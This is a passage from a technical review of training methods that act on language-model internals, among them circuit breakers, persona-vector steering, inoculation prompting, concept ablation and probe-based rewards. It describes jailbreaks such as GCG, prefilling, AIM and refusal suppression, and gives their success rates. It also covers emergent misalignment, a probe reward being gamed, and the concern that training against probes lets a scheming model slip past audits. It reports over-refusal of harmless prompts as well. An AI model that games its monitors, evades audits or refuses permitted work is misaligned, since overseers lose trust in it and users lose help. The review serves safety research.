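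The method needs two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful answers, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, which made it hard to get the activations that accompany harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore kept only the answers in the circuit-breaker set, without the requests. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusal behavior.

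During training, a frozen copy of the original model and a copy with trainable LoRA weights process the same text. With $\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ for their activations at a chosen layer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\underbrace{\max\big(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}},\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}})\big)}_{\text{harmful text}} \;+\; c_r\,\underbrace{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}\rVert}_{\text{ordinary text}}$$

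The two copies start out identical, so the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. Suppose the original activation on a harmful passage is (3, 0). Moving the new activation to (0, 2), (0, −5) or any other point at a right angle to the original brings the first term to zero, and the maximum keeps it there if the activation turns further. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its starting value while $c_r$ rises from zero to match it, so training first emphasizes disrupting harmful activations and later gives more weight to preservation.

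Any direction at a right angle to the original representation satisfies the training objective, so an interrupted model may produce incoherent text instead of a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect the interruption and showing the user a standard message.

The method was compared with refusal training and adversarial training on versions of Mistral 7B. The adversarially trained model was trained against GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the harmful answer and lets the model continue.

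| | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Attack success, GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Attack success, prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Conversation score out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Adversarial training did better than circuit breakers against GCG and requests in other languages, but worse in the other eight settings. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the adversarially trained model came from an earlier project and had a different training history. Later evaluations, such as *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024), indicated that the original tests overstated the robustness of circuit breakers.

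Zou and colleagues also used the same data to train two probes that stop the model when they detect harmful activations. They set the thresholds so that the probes interrupted ordinary conversations about as often as circuit breakers did. Over five settings, attacks on Mistral succeeded 14.3% of the time with the better probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers. So reading the representation gave most of the benefit of changing it, although the attackers did not know about the probes and did not try to fool them.

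Circuit breakers don't require finding a single correct direction, but their results depend heavily on the choice of training text. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest for similar harms, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalised better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Leaving refusals out of the retain set made the model more robust but less capable. Training failed to converge when it pushed every harmful activation towards one fixed random vector, a method researchers had previously used to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge.

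### Training towards preferred activations

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), which uses a loss on a model's activations to train it towards wanted behaviour. Like DPO, RAHF uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

RAHF first trains a model to tell good answers from bad. One version trains a single model to write preferred answers when instructed to be good, honest and helpful, and rejected answers when instructed to be the opposite. The other version trains one model on the preferred answers and a second on the rejected ones.

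The researchers then run the same answer through twice, once under each instruction (or once through each model), and subtract the activations token by token. Because the words are identical, the difference $\mathbf{v}$ reflects the change of attitude instead of the content. Finally, they train LoRA weights in the middle layers of the original model to reproduce the shift:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} - (\mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) \rVert$$

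The strength $\alpha$ was 5 in the main experiments. If the original activation is (1, 1) and the difference is (0.2, −0.1), adding five times the difference gives a target of (2, 0.5). The difference varies from token to token, so training can produce a shift that depends on the text.

When Llama 2 7B was the model being trained, GPT-4 preferred the answers of RAHF's single-model version to those of an older OpenAI model 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for DPO and 44.7% for RLHF. Human raters preferred the same version of RAHF to DPO in 41% of comparisons and preferred DPO in 21%, with the rest tied. They preferred it to RLHF in 88% of comparisons and preferred RLHF in 1%.

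RAHF's lead over RLHF is hard to trust. Simply fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers scored 73.5% in the GPT-4 comparison, so the RLHF baseline was probably badly tuned. RAHF's lead over DPO is more credible but small. On a test of two-turn conversations, DPO scored 5.68 out of 10, while the two versions of RAHF scored 5.74 and 5.51.

RAHF is sensitive to its settings. In the GPT-4 comparison, the single-model version scored 87.4% with $\alpha$ at 5, 67.5% at 10 and 70.3% at 1. Applying the two-model version to late layers instead of middle ones cut its score from 87.0% to 26.9%. Skipping the preference-learning step and relying on the model's existing representations of "good" and "bad" also gave worse results. None of these tests covers biased preferences, but the vector comes from people's choices, so it would presumably pick up a preference for flattery, as DPO would.

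### Steering towards a trait to avoid learning it

Fine-tuning can change far more than the developer intended. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to prevent such changes by steering during training. An automated pipeline takes the name and description of a trait, such as "evil", and writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite. It then subtracts the average activations for the opposite from those for the trait. The paper focuses mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information) in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned these models on datasets that cause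 the traits. One dataset, of wrong answers to mathematics questions, surprisingly made a model more evil and sycophantic as well as more prone to hallucinate.

Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait after fine-tuning suppressed the trait but lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A second method, called preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU.

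Adding "evil" to prevent evil sounds backwards, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose that the model starts at 0 along the evil direction, and that the training data are easiest to predict at 3. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make up the difference between 3 and whatever the developer has added:

| Added during training | Change the weights learn | Position after the vector is removed |
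|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 3 |
| +3 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | +6 | 6 |

In this toy model, steering too strongly toward evil during training leaves the model less evil than it was at the start, while steering away from evil makes the result worse.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers taught Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each phrased in 20 ways. Learning new facts may also teach a model to make things up, because a true statement it has never seen looks, to the model, like an invented one. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Steering after training returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy fell to 37% and MMLU scores dropped substantially. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount, with 79% accuracy and no loss on MMLU.

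Preventative steering also seemed safe on harmless data. When the training data consisted of correct medical answers, it hardly affected MMLU scores and reduced sycophancy and hallucination from already low levels to about zero. A developer can therefore use it without first proving that a dataset is harmful, but still has to guess which trait the data might induce.

### Inoculation with a prompt

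A developer can get a similar effect with inoculation prompting, which adds a written instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training data and removes it after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded each training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

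They also put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment, but the model still learned to write insecure code. The same sentence worked on two other datasets, including one about unpopular tastes in art and music that contained nothing malicious. A placebo prompt that mentioned writing code but not its flaws did not work.

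The other paper that introduced the technique, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes an experiment where the training signal favoured answers that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training produced a model that was almost as playful as one trained normally, but with almost none of the brevity. When a prompt brought out more of a trait than the training signal favoured, the researchers' model predicted that training would reduce the trait. This corresponds to the +5 row of the table.

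Inoculation prompting requires a description of the trait but no access to activations, so Tan and colleagues could run their main experiments through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The method uses the ordinary loss on text, so strictly speaking it is a form of output-based training.

However, the trait can return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) retested the "malicious, evil" version of GPT-4.1 with different instructions, some of them harmless and very different from the training instruction. Several of these instructions brought out substantial misalignment that a standard test would have missed. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that telling the inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring out misalignment, but they could not explain why.

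*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training, before the model sees the risky data. One version of the method reduced misalignment on questions like the training data to 21%, compared with 49% with no intervention. Plain inoculation prompting did better on those questions and about as well on unrelated ones.

### Are the vector and the prompt doing the same thing?

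In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, mainly on Qwen 2.5 7B. To compare the two methods at similar strength, they trained on "evil" answers written entirely in capitals and chose settings at which each method let the model learn about half of the capitalisation. An automated judge scored the models for evil from 0 to 100. On intensely evil data, the score was 91.7 without protection, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. Stronger settings gave nearly complete protection but also stopped the model from learning the harmless capitals.

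The methods differed more when the model was already evil before the protected training began. Steering lowered its final evil score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while the inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better than the rotating set of three used here. But inoculation worked better than steering on Llama 3.1 8B, where the evil score was 0.9 after inoculation and 55.8 after steering.

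Choosing the wrong vector largely removed the protection. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. A strong enough evil vector gave some protection against sycophancy, but even a strong sycophancy vector did little against evil. Even the vector for the right trait can fail. On data that teach hallucination, the hallucination vector lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

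Grant and colleagues traced some of these results to the training signal. At each token, the gradient shows which way the activations should move for the model to predict the training text better. On evil data, it initially pointed slightly towards the evil vector. Adding the vector made the gradient point away from evil instead, and the evil prompts brought its component along the vector close to zero. To test whether the gradient's direction mattered, the researchers forced it to point away from evil at every layer, without any steering. After one pass through the evil data, the evil score was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing the gradient towards evil on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, but also made the model much less coherent.

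The arithmetic in the table captures only part of this. The vector improved prediction of the evil text most at a strength of 0.75, where it supplied about as much evil as the text called for. The trained model still scored 63.3 at a strength of 1 and 33.3 at a strength of 2, and the score fell to 2.8 only at a strength of 9, although by the table's arithmetic 0.75 should have been enough to prevent the trait. Deleting the gradient's component along the evil vector, without adding anything, barely helped (89.6 against 90.0). The model can evidently learn to be evil in ways that don't depend on this one direction.

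### Explaining a concept away in preference training

Most of these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, but the idea also applies to preference training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the closed-form solution for RLHF and suppose that the reward combines scores for separate concepts:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\prod_i c_i(x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

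Here $c_i$ measures how strongly an answer expresses concept $i$. If raters tend to like flattery, one of the factors represents flattery. Steering towards flattery during training multiplies the model's probabilities by roughly that factor, so the weights only have to account for the other factors. When the developer removes the vector, this also removes the flattery. The researchers call this "explaining away" the concept. The derivation assumes that the concepts contribute independently, which is doubtful for closely related ones such as flattery and politeness.

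One study tested the idea by planting traits such as overconfidence and formality in about 5% of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B, before and during DPO. Steering during training, inoculation prompts and a correction to the reward all reduced the planted traits substantially. Filtering out the affected tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits, which have no obvious tokens to remove.

By the same reasoning, steering can reinforce a trait the developer wants. If the preference data teach that trait, steering against it during DPO makes the weights learn more of it. Bhalla and colleagues used their methods this way to strengthen safeguards and make a model more playful. A developer who steers in the wrong direction would therefore amplify a trait they meant to remove.

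Drake and Eberstadt (2026) give reason to take this risk seriously in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Nadaf reports their finding that steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it, though they ran each condition only once. They also found that training a 32-billion-parameter chat model on insecure code with LoRA moved its activations towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning of the same model moved them away. Nadaf used LoRA, as did Grant and colleagues, so their results may not hold for developers who update all the weights.

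### Blocking a direction during training

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced a method that removes a concept during training instead of supplying one. Concept ablation fine-tuning projects the chosen direction out of the activations, using the same formula as run-time steering. Later layers never receive the component along that direction, so changing it at that point doesn't affect the loss. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal to change it, and the model has to fit the data using other concepts. After training, the model runs without the projection.

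To find the directions, the researchers fine-tuned a model once without protection and compared its activations with the original's, using principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. They then read the texts that activated each direction most strongly and picked out unwanted themes, such as crime, violence and secrecy. This takes a lot of manual work but needs no examples of the misaligned behaviour. It could therefore help when a developer suspects that training will generalise badly but can't produce the bad behaviour in tests.

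In models trained on insecure code, the method reduced emergent misalignment 18-fold for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6-fold for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not achieve the same balance between reducing misalignment and learning the task. The researchers also used the method to stop a model from choosing pronouns by a profession's stereotypical gender, even though every training example fitted the stereotype. In tests of such misleading cues, accuracy on examples that reversed the pattern sometimes rose from near 0% to near 100%.

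Random directions reduced misalignment less than the ones the researchers picked. The method also failed on a task that required separating two similar grammatical concepts, because the researchers could not find clean directions for them. Even a good direction may be "leaky", meaning the model can represent the same concept in another way. And if training blocks one unwanted lesson, the model could still learn a different unwanted lesson instead.

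Preventative steering and concept ablation seem to be opposites, and readers of the original post asked how both could work. One reader suggested that setting a component to zero may itself act as steering. For example, if the activations normally have a component of −2 along the misaligned direction, setting it to zero moves them towards misalignment. In response, one of the researchers tested the effects on activations and gradients separately. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, changing only the activations did nothing, and blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. Concept ablation therefore sometimes works in the same way as preventative steering, but nobody yet knows how to predict when.

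Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen 2.5 14B by having it read the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice led it to give misaligned answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions. Projecting out the persona directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Projecting out the persona directions only after training removed just 36% of the misalignment.

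The protected model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, whereas the models trained with concept ablation on insecure code kept the narrow skill they were trained on. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice may be part of the reckless persona. If so, the method can separate a persona from a technical skill such as coding, but not from behaviour that acts out the persona.

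### Training a personality under attack

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to make models resist harmful requests without showing them any. They used 66 statements like those in personality tests. They trained the model to agree with 45, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which express malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

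The training method is latent adversarial training. For each statement $x$ with correct response $y$, software searches for the small change $\delta$ to the activations that does most to make the model give the wrong response, and then updates the weights $\theta$ to give the right one anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x, y, \delta)$$

Training still targets the model's text, but the model has to produce it while its activations are disturbed. Earlier versions used at least 150,000 harmless examples and between 500 and 4,500 harmful ones. Training on the 66 statements takes 5 to 10 minutes.

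On Llama 3 8B, training on personality statements reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 27% to 0%, and of another automated attack called TAP from 26% to 6%. The earlier version of latent adversarial training protected the model about as well, but it cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 45.8%, while training on personality statements cut it only to 73.7%. The gains on Llama 2 were much smaller, with GCG's success rate falling from 40% to 34% and TAP's from 21% to 20%. Le and colleagues also chose their final settings from a large search based on how well the models resisted attacks, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

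The choice of statements matters because no one has to choose a direction in advance. When the researchers reversed the answers so that the model agreed with the malicious statements, TAP succeeded 38% of the time, more often than against the original model.

Le and colleagues claim that performance fell by 0.9% at worst, but in their results for Llama 3 the conversation score dropped from 7.94 to 7.34 out of 10. The model also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. They present this as better calibration than the earlier method's 99.6%, but a model that refuses nearly all of these prompts has hardly learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

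## Can a model's internal signals serve as the reward?

Circuit breakers and preventative steering act on a model's activations during training. A developer can also keep the usual reinforcement learning loop but have a probe supply the reward instead of people or a reward model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) did this to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter chat model. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). Others have drawn rewards from different internal signals. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a framework in which models learn with no external reward at all.

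Hallucination is a natural test because ordinary rewards for it take a lot of work to compute. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem instantly, but checking a biography takes a web search for nearly every claim. In the experiment, a typical long answer from Gemma contained about 65 checkable claims, of which about 15 were false.

### From fact-checking to a reward

The researchers first needed labelled examples, so they had Gemma answer about 20,000 questions on biography, medicine, law and other subjects, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It marked 65% of about 5 million claims as supported and 23% as unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then had to respond to each unsupported claim, and it maintained 39% of them. Gemini graded the other responses and found that only 15%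 of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew it.

These labels served to train four probes on the activations of the original Gemma. The probes are small networks with attention, so they can pick up more than a single direction. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Gemma answers a question, and the first probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends.
2. The second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. A score of 0.7 or more triggers a check.
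3. In a separate context, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short continuation to suit. In one case the trained model had credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles and corrected the number to seven.
4. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Each estimates the probability $p$ that the new text resolves the error.
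5. Reinforcement learning updates the weights. The model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the reward for a retraction is lower:

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\text{clip}(p-\lambda)$$

Here "clip" limits a number to the range from 0.1 to 0.95, and $\lambda$ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a correction earns 0.9 and a retraction earns 0.52. The original Gemma also checks that each response is legible and specific. Responses that fail these checks earn zero or slightly less.

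The model earns no reward for maintaining a claim, even when the claim is true and the second probe flagged it by mistake. Before training, Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of such claims. After 360 training steps it maintained almost none, so in practice maintaining was no longer one of its three options. The damage is limited because the probes wrongly flag only about one true claim per answer.

### What the 58% reduction includes

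Prasad and colleagues report that the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test questions when run together with probes that flag claims as it writes. Software inserts each correction or retraction right after the flagged claim, and the model continues from there. In the best setting, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim and the reward probes choose one.

| Reduction in hallucinations | Fewer errors from training alone | Fewer errors after seeing corrections | Errors resolved | Total |
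|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma with probes | 0% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained model, corrections kept out of the answer | 10.0% | 0% | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
| The same, best of 32 responses | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

Without the probes, the trained model makes only 10% fewer false claims, or about 15.8 per answer instead of 17.5. The total number of claims per answer hardly changed, so the model didn't achieve this by saying less. The reduction is a by-product, because the reward scored corrections and retractions, not the original claims. Practice at correcting errors apparently made the model a little less likely to make them.

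More than half of the headline reduction in hallucinations requires no training. Inserting the original Gemma's own corrections, most of which are bad, reduces hallucinations by 30.9%, perhaps because the model becomes more cautious once its answer contains a few retractions. The fairest way to measure what reinforcement learning added is to compare the first and third rows, which both use a single response per claim. The original Gemma leaves 69.1% of the errors and the trained model leaves 43.4%, which is still a large reduction, at 37% fewer errors.

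The probes miss 44% of the false claims, and the model mishandles 42% of those they catch. A "resolved" error also remains in the answer, followed by its correction. About 3% of answers go badly wrong. In one about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model incorrectly wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

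Gemini produced both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent mistake in its fact-checking would go unnoticed. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Are the probes better than a judge that reads text?

The probes are cheaper to run than a Gemini grader. Over the first 300 training steps, computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818. Having Gemini grade the same 9.8 million responses would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much.

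This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per request, this would cost about $58,000. With labelling included, the probes are five to six times cheaper for a single run, and the advantage grows if a developer reuses them. A different base model would need new probes, though the labelled text might still be useful.

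Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's written judgement. They had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then selected one. A single response, with no selection, resolved 17% of the errors that the probes had caught. Selecting by Gemma's own ratings, from 1 to 10, raised this to 22%, and selecting by the reward probes' scores raised it to 34%. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's written ratings as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more.

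The result suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about errors that its written ratings don't convey. A companion post, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, gives possible reasons a model might not use such information. The model may not reliably identify the task as one that calls for facts, since people also ask models for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident but made-up claims, which raters find hard to check. Or the mechanisms that check facts may have little connection to those that generate the answer.

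But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades and the written judge was not, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of reading activations from the benefit of having labels. An ordinary reward model trained on the same grades would have been a better comparison, but the published results don't include one.

### A reward that depends only on the text

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes whatever the trained model has written. The core of the reward for a response $y$ in context $x$ is

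$$r(x,y) = g\big(\mathbf{h}_0(x,y)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_0$ stands for the frozen copy's activations and $g$ is the probe. The weights of the model in training appear nowhere in this formula. They affect the reward only by changing which text the model writes.

The method reads representations but targets the output, so it belongs in the same cell as RLHF. Its reward is also structured much like an ordinary reward model, with a small scorer on top of a language model. Prasad and colleagues accept that RLFR is one more way of learning a reward from labelled examples, but they argue that a small probe on existing features needs fewer examples than a large reward model and has less capacity to learn a wrong rule.

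RLFR therefore doesn't solve the problem that an honest model and a deceptive one get the same reward when they write the same text.

The frozen copy guards against a different problem, that a model trained against a detector can learn to satisfy the detector without behaving better. Because the probes read the copy's activations, changes to the trained model's own activations don't affect the reward unless they also change the text. The model can still learn to produce text that the probes rate too highly, as happens with over-optimisation of ordinary reward models.

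Some evidence suggests that the probes still worked after training. The reward probes selected equally good responses whether they were run on the trained model or the frozen copy, with about 55% of caught errors resolved in both cases. The monitoring probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the probes very hard. The reward didn't penalise claims that the monitoring probes would flag, so the model had no incentive to evade those probes. And if the reward probes give similar scores on both models, a response that is scored wrongly on one will probably be scored wrongly on the other. Gemini's grades are better evidence because they were not part of the training loop. By those grades, the share of caught errors that a single response resolved rose from 17% to 52%. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that much heavier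 optimisation might have a different outcome.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many safety researchers think developers should never use a model's internal signals as a training reward. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* collects some of the objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique".

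*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes the common belief that training on internals will be fragile and will also ruin probes and similar tools for auditing. Auditors want to use these tools to find out whether a model is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goals. If the tools stop working, a developer could end up with a model that still misbehaves and no reliable way to notice.

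The same post defends research on the subject. It suggests that opponents expect the research to make leading developers more likely to adopt a harmful technique, and replies that these developers would find it very troublesome to change their highly optimised training software. This is less reassuring for RLFR, because a frozen scorer can replace the reward model that many training systems already have.

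Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes to critics that a probe for an unwanted behaviour stops working if developers adjust the model by backpropagating through the probe, which means following the probe's own gradient. But the essay argues that fairly simple design changes avoid this, and cites the frozen copy, which held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Its general principle is not to fight gradient descent. If a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate-speak, for example, deleting the pirate direction from each update fails, according to the essay, because the model learns the style another way. Grant and colleagues likewise found that deleting the "evil" component of the gradient barely helped. Goodfire wants methods that change what there is to learn from the data, so that training does not push the model to find another route.

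The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a summary of an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, describes the hope in the hallucination work that not hallucinating would be easier for the model to learn than evading detection. That seems to have been true for hallucination, where admitting uncertainty is always an option, but the approach could fail for a behaviour that is harder to unlearn.

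Goodfire's answer to the worry about auditing is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another, much as researchers keep test questions out of the training data. This works only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. For instance, two probes trained on Gemini's labels would both reproduce Gemini's mistakes.

A different defence appeals to human psychology. *In (highly contingent!) defense* argues that people have an innate reward that responds to their beliefs about others, since someone can feel for a friend who is suffering far away. The reward therefore depends on an internal representation, yet compassion usually lasts a lifetime. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version, *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop*, suggests that people can't easily let their idea of what others feel degrade because they need it to be accurate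 for many other purposes. The reader adds that researchers haven't tried very hard to make probes robust in a similar way. They could try probing representations that the model needs for its ordinary work, but nobody has shown that this would protect a probe.

### Two internal rewards that failed

The clearest failure comes from *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 97, 11 and 46 and the target is 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program can check every answer, so the researchers could see exactly when the probe was wrong.

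Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98% of the time. Using it to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the researchers made its score the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while accuracy on new problems fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

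Yeung and Ramaswamy also steered the model along the probe's direction. Before this training, steering had no more effect on accuracy than a random vector did. Afterwards, at one of three strengths, it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than a random vector did. They take this as a sign that training had turned the direction into a cause of the model's behaviour, but with only 97 test cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

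*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robotics experiment in which an internal reward failed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder in Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot, to choose among candidate actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on the internal reward than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four trials are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate that a feature can accompany success without being useful for choosing actions.

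The frozen copy might explain why Goodfire's experiment succeeded where these failed. Goodfire used the same unchanged copy throughout training. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe also read a "frozen" model, but they reloaded that model from the latest checkpoint every round, so training could gradually change the activations that determined the reward.

However, the experiments differ in other ways. Goodfire's reward probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded examples of what they would later score, and they scored short responses to specific claims, with separate checks on the text. The arithmetic probe was a simple linear probe that scored a whole solution from the activations at a single token, and no other check limited the reward. Gemma is 24 times as large as the Qwen model. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and Goodfire's published results include no run in which the reward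 probes used activations from the model being trained. A frozen copy would not have helped in the robot experiment, because the robot's model wasn't trained on the reward.

### Combining an internal signal with an ordinary reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy got stable results when the probe only supplemented the checking program. In one version, they multiplied the two scores. The program gives 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer can't earn more than 0.1 whatever its probe score. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when the program supplied the whole reward. In another version, the model learned from the four of every eight attempts that the probe scored highest, and the program supplied the reward. Accuracy was 59.8%. Neither gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted one attempt per problem, so the probe may not have helped.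 It also isn't clear how to use this safeguard on tasks that no program can check, which are the tasks where developers most want an internal reward.

Bhalla and colleagues use internal signals to correct a reward based on preferences, which doesn't require a checking program. In the experiments with planted traits such as overconfidence, their correction was

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

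where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted trait and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The score can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or the position of the activations along a steering vector. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a flattery score of 1.5, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.2 and a score of 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 1, their rewards become 0.5 and 1.1, and training now favours the plain answer. Reversing the sign rewards the trait instead. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping, though not in the strict sense, since the purpose is to change which answer is best.

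The correction works only as well as the score measures flattery. If the score also responds to politeness, training will make the model ruder. A large $\lambda$ also strongly rewards low scores, so the model may learn to flatter in ways the probe doesn't detect.

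## Which method controls behaviour better under matched conditions?

Papers on steering have rarely tested fine-tuning alongside it, so most of their results can't be compared directly with results for DPO or RLHF. Each paper uses its own models, data and tests. If a steering vector halves sycophancy in one model and DPO halves toxicity in another, we can't tell from those results which method is stronger.

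Wehner and colleagues reviewed about 25 papers that compared representation engineering with fine-tuning, and found that representation engineering controlled the behaviour better in 18 and worse in 5. They warn that most of these papers were about representation engineering, which biases the count in its favour. They also counted some methods that learn from output text as representation engineering, including Cao and colleagues' preference-trained vector. The count also doesn't measure how large each win was. Still, representation engineering did better in every comparison with fewer than 500 training examples.

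### DPO against three kinds of steering

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) is the closest thing to a fair test so far. It compares DPO with three steering methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using the same 5,406 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. DPO trained the models to prefer the safe answers. Contrastive and probe-based steering each took a fixed vector from the models' activations on these answers, and flow-based steering trained a network on those activations.

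The researchers put 313 harmful requests to each model using two known jailbreaks. In AIM, the user asks the model to play an amoral character who answers everything. In refusal suppression, the user forbids the phrases that models usually use to refuse. A judge model classified each answer by whether it gave usable help, and its labels matched one researcher's on 98.6% of a sample of 624 answers. They also measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts.

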